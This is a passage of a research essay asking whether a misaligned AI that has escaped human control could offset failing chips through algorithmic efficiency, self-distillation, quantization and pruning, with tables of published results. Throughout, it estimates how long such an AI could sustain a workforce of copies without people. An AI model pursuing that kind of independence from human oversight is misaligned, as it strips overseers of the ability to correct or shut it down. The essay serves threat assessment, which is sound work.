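A twelvefold gain each year would more than offset any rate of chip failure in the field records. But Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to more and better training data. The first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Training a model of a given size on ten times as much text takes ten times the computation, so developers were partly using more computation in training to need less for inference. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference computation by a factor of 10 this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. An AI could make this trade early, while it still had most of its chips, but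 each year it would have less computation to spare for training.

Shrinking an existing model was less successful. Of the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues checked, only one was denser than its original, perhaps because developers had not trained the others for long enough. Later work found that factual knowledge does not follow the Densing Law.

### A combined estimate from late 2026

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Models | Yearly fall |
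|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Accuracy of text prediction | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× in training computation |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined capability score | Leading models, not distilled | 6× in training computation |
| MIRI | Index of ten benchmarks | Cheapest to train at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× in training computation |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | Best score for the price, 2024–2025 | 5× to 10× in price, about 3× from algorithms |
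| Xiao and colleagues | Scores on five benchmarks | 29 open models | About 12× in parameters |

In October 2026, Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, made the most recent attempt to combine such figures. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the inference estimate of 3.22× and split the rest among three training estimates: the 2.7× from 2024, 2.5× for image recognition, and only 1.1× for improvements that help equally at every scale. The result is about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli was studying whether AI could speed up its own development, and found that uncertainty about this rate mattered more than all the other inputs together.

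If an AI's chips wore out along the curve in the previous section and it could cut its chip needs by a factor of 2.5 every year, its workforce would grow until the thirteenth year, when chip losses would begin to outpace efficiency gains. At a factor of 1.5 a year, the workforce would start to shrink in the ninth year. In either case, people would have little leverage over the AI for most of a decade.

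Improving by 2.5× a year for thirteen years would reduce computing needs by a factor of nearly 150,000. A copy that needed 30 GPUs at the start would then need only a five-thousandth of one GPU. The inference data cover about a year and a half, which is far too short to support such an extrapolation. They make a tenfold reduction over a few years quite plausible, but the AI would need its improvements most in the second decade, when the chips fail fastest.

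### Growing chip supplies and old benchmarks

All these trends come from a period when the hardware used for training was growing rapidly. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth at about 4× a year over the last decade, mostly from spending more on chips rather than from better chips. Developers whose clusters keep growing have good reason to look for methods that work well on bigger clusters.

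Some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from a single old method that saves more computing at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this can happen. Suppose a new method cuts computing needs by a factor of 2 on a small cluster and 20 on a large one. As clusters grow, the measured saving over the old method rises from 2 to 20, so a trend line shows a tenfold improvement even though nobody has invented anything since. An AI with a shrinking stock of chips would save less and less from the same method. Controlled experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that much of the historical progress came from scale-dependent gains.

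The research effort was growing as well. Tadepalli cites figures showing that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3× a year, and estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort made AI only about 2.1 times as efficient. Density also rose 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT, which Xiao and colleagues attribute partly to increased investment. If yearly efficiency gains depend on a growing research effort, they would shrink once that effort stopped growing. An AI might replace the human researchers with copies of itself, but those copies would need chips too.

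Benchmark scores may also make small new models look better than they are, because developers may tune models to well-known tests or test questions may leak into the training data. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks that AI companies publicise with ones they do not. Models did slightly better on the publicised ones, by 0.12 points on the capability scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning therefore does not seem to explain most of the trend.

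A larger problem is that most of these tests are made up of exam questions, which are unlike the practical work an AI would have to do alone. In the price data, the test closest to sustained practical work is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 data points for it, and their results are consistent with no progress.

Although the price of reaching an old benchmark score fell, the cost of running a new model through a benchmark stayed level or rose over the same period, because the better models were larger and reasoned for longer. An AI that only had to keep the abilities it started with could benefit from the falling price. If rebuilding a chip industry took abilities that no model yet had, the AI would face the rising cost of more capable models.

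Even for a fixed ability, the rate of decline depends greatly on the level. The price of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31× a year, but the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the stronger models more. The first model to reach a new level may also always be inefficient, with savings that come quickly at first and then slow down. In that case, an advanced AI's computing needs could fall a great deal in its first year or two without new chips, but much more slowly by the time its hardware was wearing out.

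## Controlled experiments on training methods at small and large scale

Historical efficiency gains came both from inventing better methods and from using old ones on larger clusters, and an AI whose chips were failing could count only on new inventions. Researchers can separate the two by training the same model with and without a method, using several amounts of compute. The most detailed attempt is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose first author, Hans Gundlach, also led the study of inference prices. His team tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for the years up to 2023.

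### Removing one innovation at a time

An ablation experiment measures the value of an innovation by removing it. Researchers replace one component of a modern model with its predecessor, train the altered model from scratch and measure how much more computation it needs to reach the same error. If it needs 1.5 times as much, the component's compute-equivalent gain is 1.5. The error is usually the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it did not see in training.

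Gundlach's team used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 100,000 times smaller than the largest Llama 3 model. Most components made little difference to efficiency. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of words, gave a 1.44× gain. AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting the weights, gave a 1.67× gain over an older rule. The largest of these gains, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. Changing the schedule for how fast the model learns made less than a 5% difference.

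The gains also overlap, so the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate ones. Before the Transformer, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, suggests that the modern Transformer should need 21.7 times less computation than the LSTM. When the team compared the two directly, the gain was only 7.9×. Four changes made since 2017 should together have given a gain of 3.55× but gave only 1.33×.

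The team attributes this to how the parts of a model suit one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much engines have improved. An AI trying to reduce the compute it needs would face the same problem. If it found ten changes that each cut compute by a factor of 1.2, multiplying them would suggest a sixfold reduction, but the real one could be much smaller.

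Gundlach's team added published estimates for innovations they could not easily test: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76×, which is still only about 1/290 of 22,000×.

### Why some gains grow with the budget

The missing factor could come from methods that help more at larger scale. Part of a model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest tends to follow a power law in the computation C used for training:

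error = A × C^(−b)

A new method can lower A, which reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget. Muon, a newer rule than AdamW for adjusting a model's weights, seems to do this. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) cite results in which Muon is about 40% more efficient than AdamW across scales.

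A method can also raise the exponent b, so that the error falls faster as the budget grows. Suppose the error is C^(−0.2) with an old method and C^(−0.3) with a new one, where C is the budget divided by the budget at which the two methods tie. The old method needs C^1.5 to match the new one at C, so the gain is C^0.5, which grows with the budget.

| Budget with the new method | Error with the old method | Error with the new method | Budget the old method needs to match it | Gain |
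|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1× |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 10× |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1,000,000 | 100× |

If an AI was trained with the old method on 1,000,000 units of compute and then discovers the new method, it can train an equally good successor on 10,000 units, so it could lose 99% of its training hardware and still match its own performance. If it has only 100 units left, its successor will have four times its own error, and the old method would need only ten times as much compute to do equally well. Because the new method's curve is steeper, losing hardware also raises its error faster. Cutting compute a hundredfold multiplies the error by 4 with the new method and by 2.5 with the old.

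Gundlach's team trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million to compare how they scale. The fitted scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its training compute. The advantage was 7.9× at the error level used for the ablations and 29× at a lower error, and the team extrapolates it to 77× at the amounts of compute used in 2017. A Transformer with older versions of four components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later improvements to those components hardly changed the exponent.

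### Two changes behind most of the gain

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the budget of a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360× over the LSTM. The Transformer accounts for 352× of this.

Another 3.7× comes from correcting how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues implied that with ten times the computation, developers should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. By the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the savings from this correction grow with the amount of computation, from a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP to about 7 at 10^23.

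The remaining 2.6× comes from changes that the team treats as equally useful at every scale. Because gains multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale:

ln(352) + ln(3.7) + ln(2.6) ≈ 5.9 + 1.3 + 1.0 ≈ 8.1

The two scale-dependent changes make up about 7.2 of the 8.1, or 88% of the reconstructed log gain.

The 3,360× figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485× or 35,860×, even if the curves still matched the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also worked far more on scaling Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The 88% share is more reliable, since the two changes still account for most of the gain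 when the exponents vary. MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the experiments, summarised an earlier version of the work in which the share was 91% at a larger compute budget.

Larger experiments support the idea that a change of design can raise the exponent. Chen and colleagues made models deeper partway through training. Compared with a standard Transformer, this cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25. They also checked their prediction with a 7.4-billion-parameter model, trained with eight times as much computation as any run used to fit the curve. This gain depends on scale much less than the Transformer's does. If an AI's training budget fell from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP, the gain would shrink only from 2.7 to about 2.2 on their projection.

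The efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale. Gundlach's team counts it as a fixed 2×, but Forethought cites one study that puts it at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20× at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with the compute budget.

An AI built today already uses the Transformer and the corrected division of computation, so it cannot gain from adopting them again. Gundlach's team illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on increasingly large budgets. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

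Forethought estimated from the earlier version of the figures that training efficiency would have doubled only about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, compared with about every 7 months as budgets grew. Doubling every 13 months is still fast enough to make up for most of the chip losses in the field records. But almost all of that slower progress came from the Transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

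### Compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort innovations by whether they need scale. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at small and large compute budgets, while compute-dependent ones help at large budgets but have little effect, or even do harm, at small ones. They wanted to find out whether restricting access to chips could stop AI progress, which is close to asking what an AI could achieve as its own chips failed.

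They estimate from published results that the Transformer gives a gain of 20× to 50× and mixture of experts a gain of 7× to 11×, and they class both as compute-dependent. The 11× comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with a Llama model that differed from it in many other ways. The compute-independent innovations give much smaller gains, about 1.7× each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, an early version of the step that keeps a network's numbers in range.

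The researchers then trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at two sizes. A gain below 1 in the table means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus a faster way to compute attention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
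| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each word to earlier ones. Sparse attention uses only some of those earlier words, and multi-query attention stores less information about each word.

The experiments are weak evidence for the classification proposed by Sanderson and colleagues, who take the improvement in the last two rows as support for it. The supposedly independent gains shrank at the larger size, and the combined gain fell by almost half. If that pattern is real, these methods would help an AI more with smaller models. The figures for the last two methods at the larger size are also doubtful, because both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline there, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

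The experiments omit the Transformer and mixture of experts, which matter most to the argument. When Henry Josephson, a member of the team, summarised the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a commenter objected that the team had tested only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention. That method is meant to make inference more efficient, an effect the team had not measured. The revised paper adds sparse attention, but two methods at two similar sizes are still too few to establish a general rule.

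The commenter also disputed Josephson's claim that the largest advances needed large amounts of computation to develop. The Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly an hour on one H100. A method that works best at large scale can still look promising at small scale, as the Transformer did against the LSTM. The question of what an AI could discover with a few surviving GPUs is therefore separate from the question of how much computation its discoveries would save.

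### Better data and later stages of training

Most of these experiments hold the training text fixed, but Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the text and the training recipe. They chose a published recipe and a public text collection for each successive stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

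Together, the newest recipe and the newest data gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, again well below the 44× product of the separate gains. The yearly gain is about half the 3× that Ho and colleagues found in historical models, but if it continued, it would still make up for losing 36% of the chips each year.

Training data might not keep improving for an AI on its own. Most newer collections are better selections from the same web pages, and Patel and Han note that selection can go only so far with a fixed supply of text. But careful selection may help small models more than large ones, because a small model has less room for useless material. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets but did harm at large ones. An AI forced to train smaller successors might therefore gain more from good data than its developers did.

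None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. It has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. Forethought suspects that it depends strongly on scale, since a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it. If so, a small successor might never learn skills that its larger predecessor had learned this way. But Forethought knows of no conclusive evidence and says a clean experiment would be hard to design.

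### Training a successor and running a finished model

The experiments cast the most doubt on efficiency gains as a substitute for chips when an AI has to train successors on little hardware. An AI that had lost 99% of its chips would need a method 100 times as efficient as its developers' to train an equally capable model from scratch in the same time. In the reconstruction by Gundlach's team, only the switch to the Transformer produced a gain that large, and only at large compute budgets. The four later changes that the team tested together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.33.

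Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about proposed legal limits on the size of training runs. One proposal for an international limit cites a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability, and also calls for a ban on research into better algorithms. If much of that fall came from growing computing budgets, a limit would stay effective for longer. Chip failures would limit a misaligned AI's training runs in the same way, and that limit would tighten every year as more chips failed.

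An AI that only needs to keep running is in a much better position, because the exponent of its training curve doesn't affect how many chips it takes to run its trained weights.

Training experiments can also miss large savings in inference. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that multi-query attention gives almost no efficiency gain in training (about 1×), yet in its original tests it cut the time a model took to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Some training methods instead increase the computation needed for each answer. Teaching a model to reason at length does this, though it improved the model about as much as using ten times the pre-training computation would, according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

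The models in these experiments were trained from scratch on ordinary text, which is the hardest way to train a model. An AI could distil itself instead.

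## Experiments on distillation and quantization

When a model trains on ordinary text, it gets one right answer at each position. After "The pump failed because the seal was", it learns that the next word was "worn", although "cracked" would have been nearly as good and "purple" would have been absurd. In distillation, a larger model called the teacher processes the same text and gives a probability for every possible next token. The training program adjusts the weights of a smaller model, the student, to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's, so the student also learns that "cracked" was plausible.

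The loss can mix the correct answers with the teacher's probabilities:

loss = (1 − λ) × [−ln q(correct)] + λ × [−Σ p(a) × ln q(a)]

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, the sum covers every possible token, and λ sets how much weight the teacher gets. If the teacher gives "worn" 60% and "cracked" 40%, while the student gives them 50% and 20%, the first bracket is 0.69 and the second is 1.06, mostly because the student's probability for "cracked" is too low. With λ at 0.5, the loss is 0.88.

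### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students learned only from the teacher's probabilities (λ = 1), which worked about as well as the best mixture of distillation and ordinary training. Distillation produced better students than ordinary training when text or computation was limited. With enough text or computation, ordinary training matched or beat distillation, and larger students needed more of it to reach that point.

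Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to train a small model, but does not raise the best performance that a model of its size can reach. This result is about predicting text, and it may not hold for reasoning and agent work. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek also distils its models after their main training, as part of teaching them these skills.

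Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's prediction error. Lowering that error helps up to a point, but once the teacher is far enough ahead, the student can no longer imitate it well, and further improvements in the teacher make the student worse. An AI much more capable than its intended student might therefore have to distil a mid-sized model first and use that as the teacher.

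Distillation also needs hardware to run the teacher. If developers must train a teacher to produce only one student, they do better to spend the same computation on training the student directly, but an AI that distils itself already has a teacher. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. Suppose the teacher uses 32 billion parameters per token, the student uses 3 billion, and the student learns from a trillion tokens. The teacher's predictions take 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP and the student's training takes 1.8 × 10^22. Thirty GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would finish in about 11 weeks. An AI with only enough hardware for one copy of itself could do this, though it could do little else in the meantime. It is less clear whether such a small student would be useful to it.

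### Rounding and the memory budget

Quantization keeps all the parameters and stores each one less precisely. The basic formula is

rounded weight = s × round(w / s)

where w is the original weight and s is a scale that fits a small set of allowed values to the weights. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. With s = 0.1, the weights 0.21, −0.70, 0.04 and 0.33 become 2, −7, 0 and 3, so the model computes with 0.2, −0.7, 0 and 0.3. If the last weight were 7.0, s would have to rise to 1, and the other three would become 0, −1 and 0. One unusually large weight can thus ruin the precision of its neighbours. Engineers limit this by giving each small group of weights its own scale, which adds up to about half a bit per weight in storage.

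For a model with a trillion parameters, the weights alone take the following amounts of memory:

| Bits per weight | Memory | Chips with 80 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 7 |
| 2 | 0.25 TB | 4 |

Real 4-bit models take slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, because they also store scaling factors and developers keep some parts at higher precision. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) reports that the 4-bit release of Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, takes about 595 GB. That requires eight chips.

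Long tasks need working memory as well. A model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has read in a key-value cache. Many tasks can share the same weights, but each needs its own cache. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token in the main part of its cache, 1/437 as much as DeepSeek's first model. At the first model's rate, a task with a million tokens of context would take 389 GB, or five chips, and a hundred such tasks would take nearly 490 chips. At the new rate, the hundred tasks fit on two chips.

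For a workforce of AI copies, shrinking the cache could save more than any compression of the weights. Most of the saving comes from redesigning how the model attends to earlier text, so an AI would have to train a model with the new design to get it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) already puts the cache for a million tokens at about 2% of its size in a common 16-bit design. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at that length, the larger V4 model needs 10% of its predecessor's cache but 27% of the computation per token. A single copy has little left to gain from a smaller cache, since the cache for a million tokens now takes less than 1 GB.

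### Heavily trained models

An AI short of chips would want a small model trained on a great deal of text, and early experiments suggested that such models tolerate rounding badly. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models and measured how much their loss rose when they rounded the weights afterwards. The increase followed

damage = c × (D^x / N^y) × exp(−P / z)

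where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits, and c, x, y and z are fitted constants. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. Because x and y are similar, damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. Past a certain point, more training text made the rounded model worse. Llama 3's smallest model saw about 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the usual rule for getting the most from a training budget.

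Kumar and colleagues tested models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examined models of up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens and disputed the explanation. In one of these models, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly level for most of an 11-trillion-token run, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) near the end. In small controlled runs, models trained on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens ended with similar damage. Averaging the weights of several versions of a model reduced the damage. Heavy training therefore does not rule out rounding to 4 bits, although the final stage of training, which improves a model most, also makes it more fragile.

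Training can also use fewer bits than Kumar and colleagues suggested in 2024. They estimated that 7 or 8 bits would be best, and that going below 4 would require a model more than four times as large. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a newer 4-bit format, closely tracked an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training.

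### Scores from sixteen bits to two

Four studies from 2026 cover the range between them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tests an open model with 375 billion parameters. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, compare several rounding methods on six reasoning benchmarks. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) tests Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, on eight general benchmarks. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, tests Qwen3.8-27B on benchmarks that include DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. AIME is a mathematics competition. A range gives the results of the worst and best rounding methods.

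| Source | Model | Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* | 375B | AIME, % | 94.4 | 93.6 | – | – |
| Lian and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Reasoning, % | 74.8 | 74.1–77.3 | 64.4–74.7 | – |
| Lian and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Reasoning, % | 72.5 | 61.2–73.2 | 45.7–67.1 | – |
| *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* | Mixtral 8x7B | General, % | 72.7 | – | 70.9 | 58.7 |
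| Kim | Qwen3.8-27B | AIME, % | 97.7 | – | 98.3 | 86.0 |
| Kim | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSWE tasks solved | 44 | – | 47 | 33 |

At 4 bits, a large model loses at most about a point. The 375-billion-parameter model shrinks from 706 to 214 GiB, so it fits on three 80 GB chips instead of ten. At 3 bits, the loss depends heavily on the method. The same 30-billion-parameter model lost 0.1 points with one method and 10.4 with another. At 2 bits, every model in the table lost a lot. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 76 combinations of model, method and bit width, likewise finds that bit width alone does not determine the loss.

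General benchmarks can miss much of the damage from quantization. With the worst 3-bit method, Qwen3-4B's AIME score fell from 76.7% to 20.0%, while its average on general benchmarks fell by only 3.3 points. Small errors build up more over a long chain of reasoning than on a short question.

### Damage on long tasks

Even AIME is short compared with the work of running a power grid. DeepSWE tasks are longer, averaging about 150 tool calls (commands that the model sends to other software) and 50 minutes. Kim cites an earlier 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that came within a point of the original on AIME but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks.

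Kim's own compression method avoided this damage at 3 bits. It measures which parts of the model matter most for the text the model writes during agent work, and gives those parts more bits. At 2.5 bits, the compressed model solved 46 tasks, against 44 for the original. Each task got only one attempt, so this difference is well within the noise. Much of the earlier damage therefore came from the compression method rather than the number of bits.

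But the choice of tuning examples affects which abilities survive compression. An earlier 2-bit version, tuned only on coding sessions, scored 77.3% on AIME, and adding general material raised this to 86.0%. An AI compressing itself would need to know which abilities it was going to use, and it might have few examples to tune on for some of them, such as repairing a chip factory.

A task's final score can also hide extra mistakes along the way. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested agents that handle customer requests. In the worst case, 4-bit rounding raised the share of tool calls that went to tools the agent did not have from 19.5% to 38.3%, while the success rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, so the agent usually had time to recover. With only two allowed, the gap in success between the original and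 rounded models grew to about 17 percentage points. Errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task, and rounding mostly multiplied mistakes that the original model already made. This matters for an AI that controls machinery such as a power station, because it may not be able to try again after a wrong command.

Compressed models may also produce longer reasoning. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B generated 4% to 43% more reasoning tokens at 4 bits and 19% to 60% more at 3 bits. For Qwen3-4B, the worst 3-bit method nearly quadrupled the length. On one benchmark, the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds, compared with 285 for the original, even though the compressed format normally generates tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. The compressed model still fits on fewer chips, but those chips may not complete more tasks in the same time.

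Rounding a model's intermediate results as well as its weights is more likely to hurt performance. In *Mix-Quant* (2026), rounding both to 4 bits throughout inference substantially reduced performance on long agent tasks, and using higher precision while the model wrote its output recovered much of the loss.

Other evidence on agents is mixed. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) finds no consistent difference between 8 and 4 bits. For one model, the gap ran from 50 points in favour of 4 bits to 35 points in favour of 8, depending on the prompt, but the tests used at most twenty tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports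 that 4-bit coding agents can keep their accuracy while using tools differently and failing in different ways. Every model it tested scored zero on the hardest problems, so the comparison doesn't show how quantization affects a model at the edge of its ability, where an AI rebuilding a chip industry would often be working.

### Mixture of experts and pruning

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few small networks, called experts, to process each token. Kimi-K2.5 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, which takes about 31 times less arithmetic than using all of them. It still needs memory for all the parameters, because the next token may use different experts. The design therefore lets the same chips process more tokens, but it does not much reduce the minimum number of chips needed to run the model.

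*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a mixture of experts can outperform an ordinary model that takes up the same memory. An AI designing a successor might therefore save some memory by making it a mixture of experts, but it would have to train the successor first.

Pruning removes parameters altogether. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of shrinking Kimi-K2.5 beyond its original 4 bits. Removing half the experts kept 98.0% of its average score on six general benchmarks, and rounding the experts to 2 bits kept 94.2%. Removing half the weights within each expert, in a pattern chips can process quickly, kept 96.1%. On harder reasoning tests, this last version kept only 91.4%, and its AIME score fell from 95.7% to 84.7%.

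### Whether the savings multiply

Reducing weights from 16 bits to 4 and removing half of them cuts their storage by a factor of 5.8 in the format that Lee and colleagues used, which takes 2.75 bits per original weight. The factor would be 8 (4 from the lower precision and 2 from the removed weights) if the format didn't also have to store which weights remain.

Combining pruning with quantization can also compound the losses in ability. A 4-bit version of Kimi-K2.5 in a similar format, without pruning, kept 99.4% of the general score, but older methods that combined the two kept only 82% to 91%. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) explains that pruning and quantization can interfere with each other, so the order in which they are applied matters.

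Distilling a model may make it harder to quantize. Bits and parameters are partly interchangeable, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) treats a model with fewer bits per weight as if it had fewer parameters. A distilled student already has fewer parameters, and a small Qwen3 model lost more performance when quantized than a larger one did. If an AI distils itself to a tenth of its size but the student needs 8 bits per weight where the original needed 4, memory use falls 5-fold instead of 10-fold.

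### One-time and continuing gains

Compression is largely a one-time gain. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves a factor of 4, or about 18 months of progress at Tadepalli's rate of 2.5× a year. Even if a model worked perfectly at 1 bit, the total saving would be 16-fold, or about three years of progress. Better rounding can add little more, since Kim notes that the best codes for 2-bit weights already come within about 10% of the theoretical minimum error for weights with a bell-shaped distribution. Some of the recent fall in inference prices may reflect the switch to fewer bits, and that part cannot continue for long.

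Many developers already get most of the gain from quantization. Kimi-K2.5 was released in a 4-bit format, and DeepSeek-V4 has 4-bit experts (LMSYS, 2026). A misaligned AI built the same way would start at 4 bits, and going down to 2.5 would cut its memory needs by a factor of 1.6. With a hundredfold surplus of chips, that would extend the life of the stock by about five years if 9% of chips fail every year regardless of age, or by about five months on the wear-out curve used earlier.

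Continuing gains come mainly from training better models. The base version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, roughly matches the larger V4 model from April with a third of the parameters, or nearly half if the 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory are counted. DeepSeek credits this partly to better training data. If similar gains recurred every five months, they would outpace any rate of chip failure in the field records.

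But the new model had to train on 45 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP at 16 billion active parameters. The thirty GPUs that could distil a small student in 11 weeks would need 11 years for this, while 3,000 would need about six weeks, so an AI could make such gains only early on. The smaller model also can't fully replace a large one. DeepSeek reports that it still trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge, and making chips requires a lot of expert knowledge.

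## What deployed systems show about small hardware

People already run capable models on a single graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one top gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 (under $2,500), could run open models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. If a misaligned AI could shrink itself at that pace, a copy that began on 30 GPUs might fit on one within about a year, which is far faster than chips fail in the field records.

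### A year behind on one gaming card

Epoch AI used four measures: GPQA Diamond, a broader exam called MMLU-Pro, a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and LMArena, where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. It warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

A single model's lag behind the frontier can vary greatly between tests. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, beat the best GPQA Diamond score of June 2024, so it was less than six months behind on that test. But on LMArena it scored below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was about 18 months older. Google's Gemma 3 27B was about five months behind on LMArena and about 16 months behind on GPQA Diamond.

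Epoch AI's data also show how quickly the size needed for one score can fall:

| Model | Date | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47% | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, distilled into Qwen3 8B | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61% | 74% |
| Hunyuan-4B | August 2025 | 4.2 billion | 61% | 52% |

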